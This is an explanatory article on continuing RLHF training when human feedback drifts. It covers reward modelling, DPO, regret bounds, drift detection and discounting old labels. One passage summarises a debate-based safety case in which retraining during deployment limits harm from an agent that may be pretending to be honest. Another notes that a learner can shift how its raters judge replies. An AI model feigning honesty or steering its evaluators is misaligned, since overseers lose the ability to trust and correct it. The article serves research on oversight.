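# Training AI systems on human feedback that changes after deployment

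## The setting and what plain online learning does

Many AI systems learn from human judgements of their outputs. People rate a reply, rewrite it or pick the better of two, and training then makes replies like the approved ones more likely. For language models, these methods are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces their origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

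Developers can keep training an AI system after release, using the reactions of some of the people who receive its outputs. But people's standards change, as do the guidelines and staff of the companies that collect the judgements, so a reply that earned approval in January may draw complaints in June. This change over time in the feedback that the same behaviour would receive is called drift. Drift can be gradual or sudden, and the moment when a sudden drift happens is called a change point.

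An imaginary online shop uses a language model as its customer-support assistant. All figures given for the shop are illustrative. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant replies, the customer rates the reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the shop stores the rating. Paid reviewers also mark the better of two candidate replies to the same question. The shop then trains the assistant on the new ratings and comparisons and deploys the updated version, which answers the next customer.

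The assistant is the learner. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose outputs, which is stored in its weights. The policy is written π(y|x), the probability that the assistant gives reply y to prompt x. The teacher is whoever supplies the feedback. The shop has two teachers, its users and its reviewers, who may disagree or change at different times.

### Ratings, corrections and preference pairs

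A rating is a score for a single output, such as a thumbs up or down or a mark from 1 to 5. A correction is a better reply that the teacher writes to replace the learner's. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the one the teacher prefers. Lambert reports that developers mostly train on preference pairs and keep ratings as supplementary data. Reviewers often mark how much better one reply is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to "A" or "B" before training.

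The other two types are easy to convert into pairs. The shop can match a highly rated reply with a lower-rated reply to the same prompt, or a reviewer's rewritten reply with the original. The label only compares the two replies, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

The types of feedback also differ in timing. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings arrive all day. According to Lambert, commercial vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, under contracts that might run for six weeks, and schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead. A change in the reviewers' standards may therefore take a week or more to reach the learner, however quickly training runs.

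### From labels to a policy

To train on preference pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how a teacher's choices relate to the quality of the replies. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

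The left side is the probability that the teacher prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂, and r* is the teacher's underlying score for a reply. Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of about 1.39 gives the higher-scoring reply an 80% chance of being preferred.

The score r* has no time index, so in this model all the labels reflect one fixed standard, whenever they arrived. Reinforcement learning in general developed around fixed rewards, but human preferences, as Lambert puts it, "constantly drift". He adds that a reviewer's preferences can shift while labelling many examples in a row, though the training treats those labels as independent.

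The probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores. Chen and colleagues point out that if the teacher's scores for every reply to a prompt drop by the same amount, the comparisons look the same as before. So if the shop's reviewers became stricter about all replies equally, the change would not show up in their preference pairs, but it would lower a thumbs-up rate.

A reward model is a model trained on feedback to predict how the teacher would score an output. The developer fits it by searching for the scoring function r that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

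$$\ell(r,\mathcal{D}) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where y₊ is the preferred reply in each pair, y₋ the rejected one and 𝒟 the set of pairs. A pair to which the reward model gave an 80% chance of coming out as it did adds 0.22 to the total. A pair to which it gave 20% adds 1.61, so most of the adjustment comes from choices the model failed to predict.

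Training the policy to score well on r alone would be risky, because r is an estimate from limited data and a policy can find outputs that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, an earlier version of the learner:

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

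KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the replies that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours replies that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises J has a simple form,

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(r,x)},$$

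with Z there only to make the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the reference policy's probabilities and multiply each by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. This has a consequence for drift. Suppose that the reference policy gives thorough replies 1% of the time, that users have come to prefer them by the 80% margin above, and that β is 1. Even with a perfect reward model, the best policy under this objective gives thorough replies about 4% of the time. The penalty that guards against errors in the reward model also holds the learner near the old standard.

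Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and Z cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right).$$

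Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference policy. DPO removes a stage of training, but it makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and therefore assumes the same fixed r*.

### Speed against noise

These formulas don't specify which labels go into 𝒟. In the online version of RLHF that Chen and colleagues analyse, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, the teacher picks a reply, and the pair joins a growing dataset. The next policy comes from a fit to every pair collected so far. Feedback on outputs from the current version of the learner is called on-policy data. This method works well when r* is fixed, but when r* drifts, the dataset still includes labels that reflect outdated preferences. If 1,000 old labels favour brief replies by 80 to 20 and new ones favour thorough replies by the same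 margin, the pooled data will favour brief replies until 1,000 new labels have come in.

Plain online learning updates the learner on each new piece of feedback as it arrives, with no model of how the feedback changes. The Elo system for rating chess players is an example. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed step size multiplied by the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, shows that this is gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, one comparison at a time.

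The behaviour is easiest to see with a single number. Let the shop keep an estimate m of the share of users who approve of brief replies to delivery questions. After each label y, which is 1 for a thumb up and 0 for a thumb down, it sets

$$m \leftarrow m + a\,(y - m),$$

where a is the step size. The true rate has long been 0.8, and m has settled around it. Then a change point takes the true rate to 0.2. Each new label shrinks the expected error by a factor of 1 − a, so after n labels the expected error is 0.6(1 − a)ⁿ. Individual labels meanwhile keep knocking m about. Once m has settled, its variance v satisfies v = (1 − a)²v + a²p(1 − p), which gives v = p(1 − p)·a/(2 − a), where p is the true rate. Here p(1 − p) is 0.16 both before and after the change.

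| Step size a | Labels until the expected error halves | Labels until it is below 0.05 | Standard deviation of the settled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 248 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 23 | 82 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 0.09 |

With a = 0.01, the expected estimate takes about 69 labels to fall to the halfway point of 0.5. Until then, the shop still estimates that most users like a style that four in five now dislike. Delivery questions may draw that many labels in an afternoon, but a topic that draws ten ratings a week needs about seven weeks.

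A large step size, however, makes the estimates noisier. Suppose the shop wants to choose between two wordings with true approval rates of 0.25 and 0.20, and keeps a separate estimate for each. Using a normal approximation, the worse wording has the higher estimate about 12% of the time with a = 0.01. With a = 0.1, this happens about 36% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

The step size a controls both noise and lag, so changing it to reduce one increases the other. If the true rate jumps between 0.8 and 0.2 every N labels, the average squared error is roughly 0.08a from noise plus 0.18/(aN) from lag, and the sum is smallest near a = 1.5/√N. That is 0.015 for a jump every 10,000 labels and 0.075 for a jump every 400. The best step size therefore depends on how often the teacher changes, which plain online learning does not estimate.

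The Stanford text says that user preferences evolve and that online methods "naturally adapt". With a fixed step size they do, at the speeds in the table. They adapt much less well with the shrinking step sizes that make Elo converge to the maximum-likelihood answer. With a = 1/n, for example, the estimate is the average of all labels since the beginning, so new labels move it less as old ones accumulate. A language model's learning rate plays roughly the role of a, but an update on delivery questions also shifts replies on other topics, so the table is a guide to the direction of the effects and not their size.

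### Static and dynamic regret

Whether a method copes with drift depends on what one compares it with. Theorists of online learning measure a method by its regret, the total by which it falls short of some comparator. Let f_t(x) be the loss from choice x at step t, and x_t the choice the learner makes. Static regret compares the learner with the best single choice for the whole period:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{u}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u).$$

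Dynamic regret compares it with a comparator that may change at every step to suit the current feedback:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{u} f_t(u).$$

Static and dynamic regret differ only in where the minimum is taken. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) notes that dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, since a comparator that may change can also stay fixed.

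The gap between static and dynamic regret can be very large. In an example with 2,000 delivery questions, users approve of 80% of brief replies and 20% of thorough ones for the first thousand questions, and the reverse for the second thousand. An assistant that always answers briefly collects 1,000 approvals on average, as does one that always answers thoroughly. No fixed style does better, so either assistant has zero static regret. A comparator that switches styles at the change point collects 1,600, so the dynamic regret is 600. If users keep reversing their preference every thousand questions, dynamic regret keeps growing by an average of 0.3 approvals per question.

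An assistant that tracked the approval of its current style with a = 0.01, and switched when the estimate fell below one half, would lose only about 41 approvals by switching late. Measured by static regret, it would beat the best fixed style by 559 approvals, but that margin is a poor measure of how well it followed the users.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, point out that algorithms that come close to the best fixed choice may incur regret that grows in proportion to time when the target moves, although they can often be adapted to do well. The best achievable performance depends on how far the comparator moves. The standard measure of this is the path length P_T, which *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) defines as the sum of the distances between successive comparators. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate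 valleys where a search could get stuck), *Dynamic Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best achievable dynamic regret is of order √(T(1 + P_T)).

If the comparator never moves, this bound is √T, and the average shortfall per step approaches zero as T grows. Over 10,000 steps, the bound is 100 with a fixed comparator and 1,000 with a path length of 99, up to a constant factor. If the comparator moves a fixed distance at every step, the bound grows in proportion to T and no longer guarantees that the average shortfall shrinks. No algorithm can follow a teacher whose standard keeps moving that fast unless something about the movement is predictable.

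### Why online training is the default

Developers have a good argument for continuing to train in deployment anyway. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, developers don't need to foresee every unusual input. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases corrects it before the damage adds up.

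The formal version uses two quantities. One is ρ, the largest difference in expected utility that a single output can make, on the assumption that the system behaves well ever after. The other is k, the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take account of a given piece of data. The goal is total utility within

$$O(\rho\, k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would have achieved, meaning a model that acts as its overseers intend. In words, total loss grows as the worst single loss times the update delay times the square root of time.

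To see why this might hold, we can start from a run in which the aligned model makes every decision and hand the decisions to the learner one by one. Each handover adds the difference between the two outputs at that step to the shortfall. The sum of these differences is the whole shortfall, and it is a regret. If the loss is convex and the aligned comparator is fixed, stochastic gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the loss on incoming data) keeps the sum within the bound.

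Suppose a bad reply in the shop costs at most £20 and updates come every 100 replies. Ignoring the constant, the bound after a million replies is £2 million, a tenth of the £20 million it would cost if every reply were as bad as possible. After 100 million replies, the bound is a hundredth of the maximum. After only 10,000 replies, though, it equals the maximum and is therefore uninformative. If the assistant could empty a customer's account in one reply, ρ would be so large that the argument would not apply.

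Christiano acknowledges that the proof does not carry over to neural networks, because their loss is not convex. He expects a similar bound to hold against the best model that training can find. In 2021 he wrote that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this picture, but he did not name any. Low-stakes settings can still be harmful, and he describes a world that deteriorates in many small ways, none of which humans understand.

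Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, have since applied the argument to safety planning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent inside its own datacentre is safe. Two copies of the agent debate whether an answer is right, a simulated human judge decides, and the verdict determines the reward. During deployment the debates continue and the company retrains the agent every k steps, so that the error rate stays below a chosen ceiling even if the agent meets unfamiliar questions or has only been pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong case of this kind today.

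They state that Christiano's bound holds "with a perfect training objective", and their plan retrains the agent during deployment using the same reward function as in training. This is reasonable for their case, since they restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude those that involve value judgements. They argue that random errors by the judges should average out in training, while systematic errors would not. Their online training therefore corrects a learner that strays from a fixed standard, but does not by itself cover the case where the teacher changes.

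A changing teacher can break the guarantee in two ways. Suppose the shop's customers come to need thorough replies because the products have become more complicated, and their ratings reflect this at once. The training objective is then correct at every step, but the best policy moves, and a bound against a fixed comparator no longer describes the loss. Christiano allows for a comparator that changes along with the learner and expects similar methods to handle it. In the convex case, the bound would then include the extra factor for path length. Now suppose the customers' needs stay the same, but the reviewers are short of time and begin to favour whichever reply is quicker to read. The labels may shift just as much, but the objective is now wrong, and faster updates only lead the assistant sooner to replies that serve its customers worse.

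## Finding out what has changed

The labels alone rarely show why they have shifted. Suppose the shop's reviewers preferred brief replies to delivery questions in January and thorough ones in April. This shift could have at least six causes, and some call for opposite remedies.

### Six causes that look alike

The teacher may now want something different, as would happen if the products became more complicated. Or a written rule may have changed, for example if the shop now requires every reply to state the refund policy. In that case, the reviewers still want what they wanted before, and the change has an exact date.

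Grading may have sharpened the teacher's criteria. After a few hundred replies, a reviewer notices that brief ones often leave out the delivery date, and she begins to mark them down. She wants the same things from a reply as she did in January, but her labels now capture them better. Different people may also be giving the feedback now, because the vendor has moved its experienced staff to another contract or the shop has started selling in a new country.

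The learner itself can contribute to a change in feedback. The teacher may be reacting to its recent behaviour, so that a thorough reply earns more credit after weeks of curt replies than after weeks of long ones. Feedback is called policy-dependent when its sign or size depends on the learner's recent behaviour, and people gave such feedback in an experiment where they trained a virtual dog. Or the learner may have changed how the teacher judges replies. For example, customers who have received many long, confident replies may now take length as a sign of care.

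If customers now want something different, the assistant should follow the new labels. If the vendor has changed its staff, following the new labels would make the assistant's style depend on which staff the vendor assigns. If the assistant has influenced its customers, following the new labels would strengthen that influence.

### Stale reward models

All six causes come from the teacher. A stale reward model can produce similar symptoms even when the teacher has not changed, because it makes errors when the learner's outputs have moved away from those in the reward model's training data.

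*Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment Through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reward model gradually loses its ability to tell better replies from worse ones. The developer fits the reward model to replies from an early version of the policy, and training then changes the replies. A preprint on the same method, *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), measured this on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled two replies from the policy and recorded the difference between their rewards. The variance of these differences fell as training went on. This suggests that the reward model was getting worse at telling replies apart, but if the replies had become more alike, even a perfect reward model would have given them closer scores.

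Their remedy needs no new labels. It first shifts the reward model's parameters slightly in the direction that spreads out its scores for current replies. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old preference pairs at the shifted parameters and applies the resulting gradient to the original ones. This gives more weight to old pairs that help to separate the new replies. Human judges compared the trained policy with its supervised starting point on 100 prompts. The trained policy won 44% of the comparisons on helpfulness after one round, 69% after three and 65% after four. The method would not help the shop if its reviewers had changed, since it treats the January labels as still correct.

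The shop can tell a stale reward model from a change in the reviewers by asking them to label old replies again. Suppose the reward model predicts 75% of the reviewers' choices on January's replies but only 60% on April's. If it still predicts 75% of their choices when they relabel the January replies, the reviewers have probably not changed and the reward model is stale. If it predicts only 60%, the reviewers have changed. The shop should also check how often two reviewers agree on April's pairs, because improved replies may be closer in quality and harder to rank.

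### Evidence that criteria change during grading

The sharpening of criteria is the easiest of the six causes to overlook, because grading alone can cause it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this effect criteria drift. In the study, nine practitioners who build products on language models used EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks. They had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs and write checks while thinking aloud. The standard task was to extract well-known names from 100 tweets.

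Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output with an extracted name that was not a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One knowingly gave bad grades to acceptable outputs to stay consistent with earlier grades, so a person's judgment can change even when their labels do not.

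The study is small and qualitative, and covers single sessions on a task that most participants had not chosen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. If so, people may change their criteria again with every new version of the learner.

Later work with other groups supports the effect. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024; presented at CHI 2026), ten experts and ten lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for a prompt, then revised them after reading three outputs. Both groups added criteria in response to errors and gaps. The nutrition experts had written no criteria about understandable wording beforehand, and wrote 4.2 on average afterwards. Criteria also converged on features that the outputs happened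 to have, such as bulleted lists, so people may have been fitting their standards to the examples rather than discovering them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers had told everyone to refine or add criteria, and no comparison group reconsidered its criteria without seeing outputs.

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) compared labels directly in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Twenty-five people each labelled techniques of social influence in 30 dialogues, then in about 174 others over two weeks, then in the first 30 again from scratch. The psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences per dialogue the first time and 3.27 the second, while the adolescents, parents and teachers went only from 2.45 to 2.51. The average number of techniques identified hardly changed. Changes to the written answers were mostly refinements, which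 fits the idea of sharpening, although a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may have contributed to them.

Reviewers' criteria can change without improving. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots grew familiar with the criteria over two rounds but did not necessarily become more accurate. Some valued apparent effort and length above factual accuracy. An organization that finds its reviewers' criteria changing should ask them why before adopting the new standard.

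### Relabelling an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs that the teacher labels again at intervals. Since the outputs stay the same, a change in the labels cannot come from new prompts or from the learner's new replies. But people often contradict themselves without having changed their standards, so the change must be compared with how much the labels differ when the teacher repeats them after a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones.

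The repeats should be blind, so the shop mixes old pairs into ordinary batches without marking them. It also reverses the order of the two replies so that a rater who habitually picks the left-hand one does not appear consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined delayed, reversed repeats with catch items, which are pairs of identical replies that anyone paying attention should rate as fully similar. Raters gave the top score in 46 of 48 of these judgements. Catch items matter because repeated labelling can itself make people careless or tired, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020), which also warns that it takes time and money.

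The same people should do the relabelling, because a change of annotators can affect the labels more than anything else that has changed. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had six annotators judge images again after five months, and their scores correlated more closely with their own earlier scores than with other people's. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, against 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who had stayed, so anyone who looked only at the pooled rate would have seen a sharp rise in stigma.

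In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart, and hid the same human-written idea in both as an anchor. Between the waves, they tuned the system that selected ideas to match the first ratings. The second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the anchor's score rose by 0.44. After subtracting each person's change on the anchor, they found no gain in the AI ideas (−0.16 points, 95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). The anchor changed how the higher scores could be interpreted, though a single anchor can settle little about whether the ideas improved.

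They conclude that the apparent improvement came from drift. The evidence does not establish this, because the rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant and the final interval still includes a real gain of 0.29. With one anchor per person, most of the uncertainty comes from the anchor. The weights that researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. A uniform change in leniency does not show up in preference pairs, so an anchor set should include some single replies with ratings.

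### A worked example

The shop's reviewers label 400 anchor pairs in January. When they relabel them within the week, 78% of the new labels match the originals. In April, the same reviewers relabel the pairs again and 70% match. If the two percentages came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{400}+\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{400}}\approx 0.031,$$

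which puts the fall of 8 points at about 2.6 standard errors.

The samples are not independent, since they contain the same pairs. An easy pair tends to match both times and a hard one to fail both times, so only the pairs that switched give evidence of change. Let b be the number of pairs that matched in the first week but not in April, and c the number that did the reverse. The fall from 312 matches to 280 means that b − c = 32. If nothing had changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and the standard error of b − c would be √(b + c). If b is 66 and c is 34, for example, the fall is 32/√100 = 3.2 standard errors. This method, called McNemar's test, usually detects a change with fewer labels than a test on independent samples because it removes the variation in difficulty between pairs.

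If ten reviewers each label 40 pairs, the switches are not independent either, because one reviewer's change of mind affects all 40 of her labels. The shop should compute the change for each reviewer and test whether the ten changes average to zero. If two reviewers account for the whole fall, the shop should talk to them before any retraining.

The test also doesn't show whether the reviewers' preferences have changed or they have become less careful. In a simple model, each label differs from the reviewer's settled preference with probability e, so two labels for the same pair agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 78% within the week means e is about 13%. The April figure could then mean that preferences reversed on about 14% of the pairs, or that no preference changed and e rose to 23%. To find out, the reviewers can label the pairs once more in the same week of April. The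 two sets of April labels should agree 78% of the time if preferences changed, or about 64% if the reviewers became less careful.

### Separating the causes

A real change among the same reviewers rules out a change of staff but leaves the other causes possible. A change in the written guidelines is the easiest cause to test. On the same day, the shop gives a random half of the reviewers the January guidelines and the other half the April ones. A difference between the halves comes from the guidelines.

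Reviewers' preferences may shift because grading has sharpened their criteria or because what they want has changed over time. To find out which, the shop can compare reviewers who started in January with similar recruits who start in April. If the April recruits begin where the January recruits began, the veterans have probably learned from grading. If they begin with the veterans' current preferences, something outside the grading has changed. Agreement between reviewers is another clue. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts again, and their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. This suggests that they had moved towards a shared reading, though some convergence was likely anyway if the researchers chose texts whose first scores were far apart.

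To test whether reviewers are reacting to the assistant's recent behaviour, the shop mixes the same anchor pairs into two kinds of batch, one with the assistant's current replies and one with replies from the January version. It assigns reviewers to the batches at random on the same day, so a difference in the anchor labels shows that the surrounding replies affect reviewers' judgement.

Customers do not relabel anchor sets, so the shop keeps a random 5% of them on the January version of the assistant. The two groups normally rate different replies, so to make their ratings comparable, the shop occasionally gives both groups the same fixed replies to the same common questions. If both groups' ratings of these replies shift in the same way, the cause lies outside the assistant's updates. If only the updated group's ratings shift, the updates caused it, through either a reaction or influence.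 To tell which, the shop can return some of the updated group to the January version. A reaction should fade as these customers get used to the old style, while influence should last longer, although the two are not sharply distinct.

### Detecting when a change happened

Anchor checks every three months leave the date of a change uncertain. The shop can instead slip 50 anchor pairs a week into ordinary batches and run a change detector on the results. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, comes from industrial quality control. Let x_t be 1 if the t-th anchor label matches the original and 0 if it does not, and let p₀ be the normal rate of matches. Starting from S₀ = 0, the rule is

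$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + p_0 - k - x_t\big), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

The allowance k is usually half the fall one wants to detect. With p₀ = 0.78 and k = 0.04, each mismatch adds 0.74 to the sum and each match subtracts 0.26. While the match rate stays at 78%, the sum drifts down by an average of 0.04 per label and keeps returning to zero. If the match rate falls to 70%, the sum climbs by an average of 0.04 per label. With h = 8, an alarm follows such a fall after about 150 labels, or three weeks, and false alarms occur roughly once in 2,000 labels. A higher h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

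CUSUM needs a known normal rate. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, works without one. It keeps a window of recent results and tries every split of the window into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part when the two averages differ by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)\ln\frac{4\,(n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}})}{\delta}},$$

where n_old and n_new are the sizes of the parts and δ sets the tolerated chance of a false alarm. After 10,000 stable labels and with δ = 0.05, a fall in approval from 80% to 20% triggers ADWIN after about 19 new labels. A fall from 78% to 70% takes about 1,200. The rule therefore suits plentiful customer ratings better than a small anchor set. Neither detector identifies a cause: on raw ratings, an alarm could equally come from new prompts or worse replies.

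Some changes show in behaviour before anyone gives a rating. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2020) describes a way to infer what a person wants from short windows of their actions. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for the rewards that would make the observed actions sensible. After each window, it updates a probability distribution over those rewards, and a large divergence between successive distributions signals a change of intent. It tracked both gradual and sudden changes, but only in simulation. The shop could apply the same approach to the help pages customers open after a reply. This would detect when customers want something new, but not whether the assistant caused the change.

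### From cause to remedy

The first step in handling a change of staff is to record the source of each label. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses M sources whose preference probabilities each deviate from one fixed ideal by a total of at most ω over K rounds. Its algorithm weights comparisons to allow for these deviations and has regret of order √(K/M) + ω. Pooling all the labels as if they were unbiased can lead to regret as high as ω√K. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, the regret is 100 for the algorithm and up to 5,000 for pooling, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result does not cover changes in what people want, since it assumes the ideal stays fixed.

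| Cause | Test that points to it | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's wants change | The same raters relabel anchors differently, new recruits agree with them, and users on the unchanged model shift too | Give recent feedback more weight |
| A written rule changes | Old and new guidelines produce different labels on the same day | Give the model the current rule and relabel the pairs it affects |
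| Criteria sharpen through grading | The change follows a rater's experience, not the date | Write down the new criteria, check them and relabel early pairs |
| Different people give the feedback | Continuing raters are stable and new ones differ | Keep sources separate and weight them to match the intended users |
| The teacher reacts to recent behaviour | Anchor labels depend on the surrounding replies | Read labels as relative to recent behaviour |
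| The learner has influenced the teacher | Only users of the updated model shift, and the shift persists | Stop rewarding the affected behaviour and judge it with users on the unchanged model |
| None: the reward model is stale | Anchor labels are stable, but the reward model errs on new outputs | Collect labels on current outputs and refit the reward model |

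## Deciding how much old feedback should count

When what the teacher wants has changed, the learner should give recent feedback more weight than old feedback. Deciding how much more is difficult because it involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as choosing the step size. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes this as a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting".

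### Four ways to forget

The shop's estimate m of the share of users who approve of brief replies can illustrate all four methods. Let y_s be the label at step s. A sliding window averages only the last τ labels:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{s=t-\tau+1}^{t} y_s.$$

Each new label pushes out the oldest one, so the shop has to store the last τ labels.

Exponential discounting keeps every label but multiplies its weight by a discount factor γ for each step of age:

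$$m_t = \frac{\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{t-s}\,y_s}{\sum_{s\le t}\gamma^{t-s}}.$$

The shop needs to store only the two sums. At each step it multiplies both by γ, then adds the new label to the upper sum and 1 to the lower one. Once the record is long, this is the same as m ← m + (1 − γ)(y − m), which is online learning with a fixed step size of 1 − γ. Online learning with a fixed step size therefore already discounts old labels, but nobody chose the rate with drift in mind. The shop can instead discount by date rather than order of arrival. If the number of ratings triples before Christmas, discounting per label cuts the assistant's memory to a third as many days, while discounting per day leaves it unchanged.

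A scheduled restart averages the labels since the last restart, at step t₀, and starts again from nothing every Δ labels:

$$m_t = \frac{1}{t-t_0}\sum_{s=t_0+1}^{t} y_s, \qquad t_0 \leftarrow t \ \text{ when } \ t-t_0=\Delta.$$

Restarting after a detected change uses the same average but moves t₀ only when a detector such as CUSUM or ADWIN raises an alarm.

We can compare a window with discounting by setting them so that their settled estimates have the same variance. A discount factor of 0.99 matches a window of 199 labels. In the earlier example, where the true approval rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the discounted estimate moves faster at first, getting halfway to the new rate after 69 labels, while the windowed one takes 100. But the windowed estimate comes within 0.05 of the new rate sooner, after 183 labels rather than 248, and after 199 it contains no labels from before the change.

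| Method | Drift it suits | What the developer must set |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Sudden changes that come at a roughly known rate | The window length τ |
| Exponential discounting | Gradual drift, or drift of unknown form | The discount factor γ |
| Scheduled restart | Drift whose total size is roughly known | The interval Δ |
| Restart on a detected change | Rare, large and sudden changes | The alarm threshold |

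Scheduled restarts work with any learning method, since the developer only has to reset it and run it again. However, estimates are noisy just after each restart. With ten labels and a true rate of 0.8, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.13. Restarting only after detecting a change avoids this noise while the teacher is stable. But if the teacher drifts slowly, the developer may detect the change late, and outdated labels accumulate in the meantime.

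For a language model, the same choices apply to the preference pairs. A window removes old pairs, discounting multiplies each pair's term in the loss by its weight, and a restart retrains the model from the reference policy on only the pairs since t₀.

### What bandit theory guarantees

Most of the theory comes from work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. The shop faces such a problem if it chooses among several reply styles and gets ratings only for the one it used. Drift makes the problem harder, because a style that did badly in January may be the best one now, and the shop won't find out unless it tries that style again.

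Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, adapted a standard rule called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. UCB gives each option a score, its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest. In the discounted version, the score of option i is

$$\bar X_t(\gamma,i) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\xi\,\log n_t(\gamma)}{N_t(\gamma,i)}}.$$

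Here X̄ is the discounted average reward of option i, N the discounted number of times the learner has picked it, n the sum of N over all options, B the largest possible reward and ξ a constant. While the learner doesn't pick an option, its N shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so its bonus grows until the learner picks it again. The sliding-window version works the same way but uses only the last τ plays.

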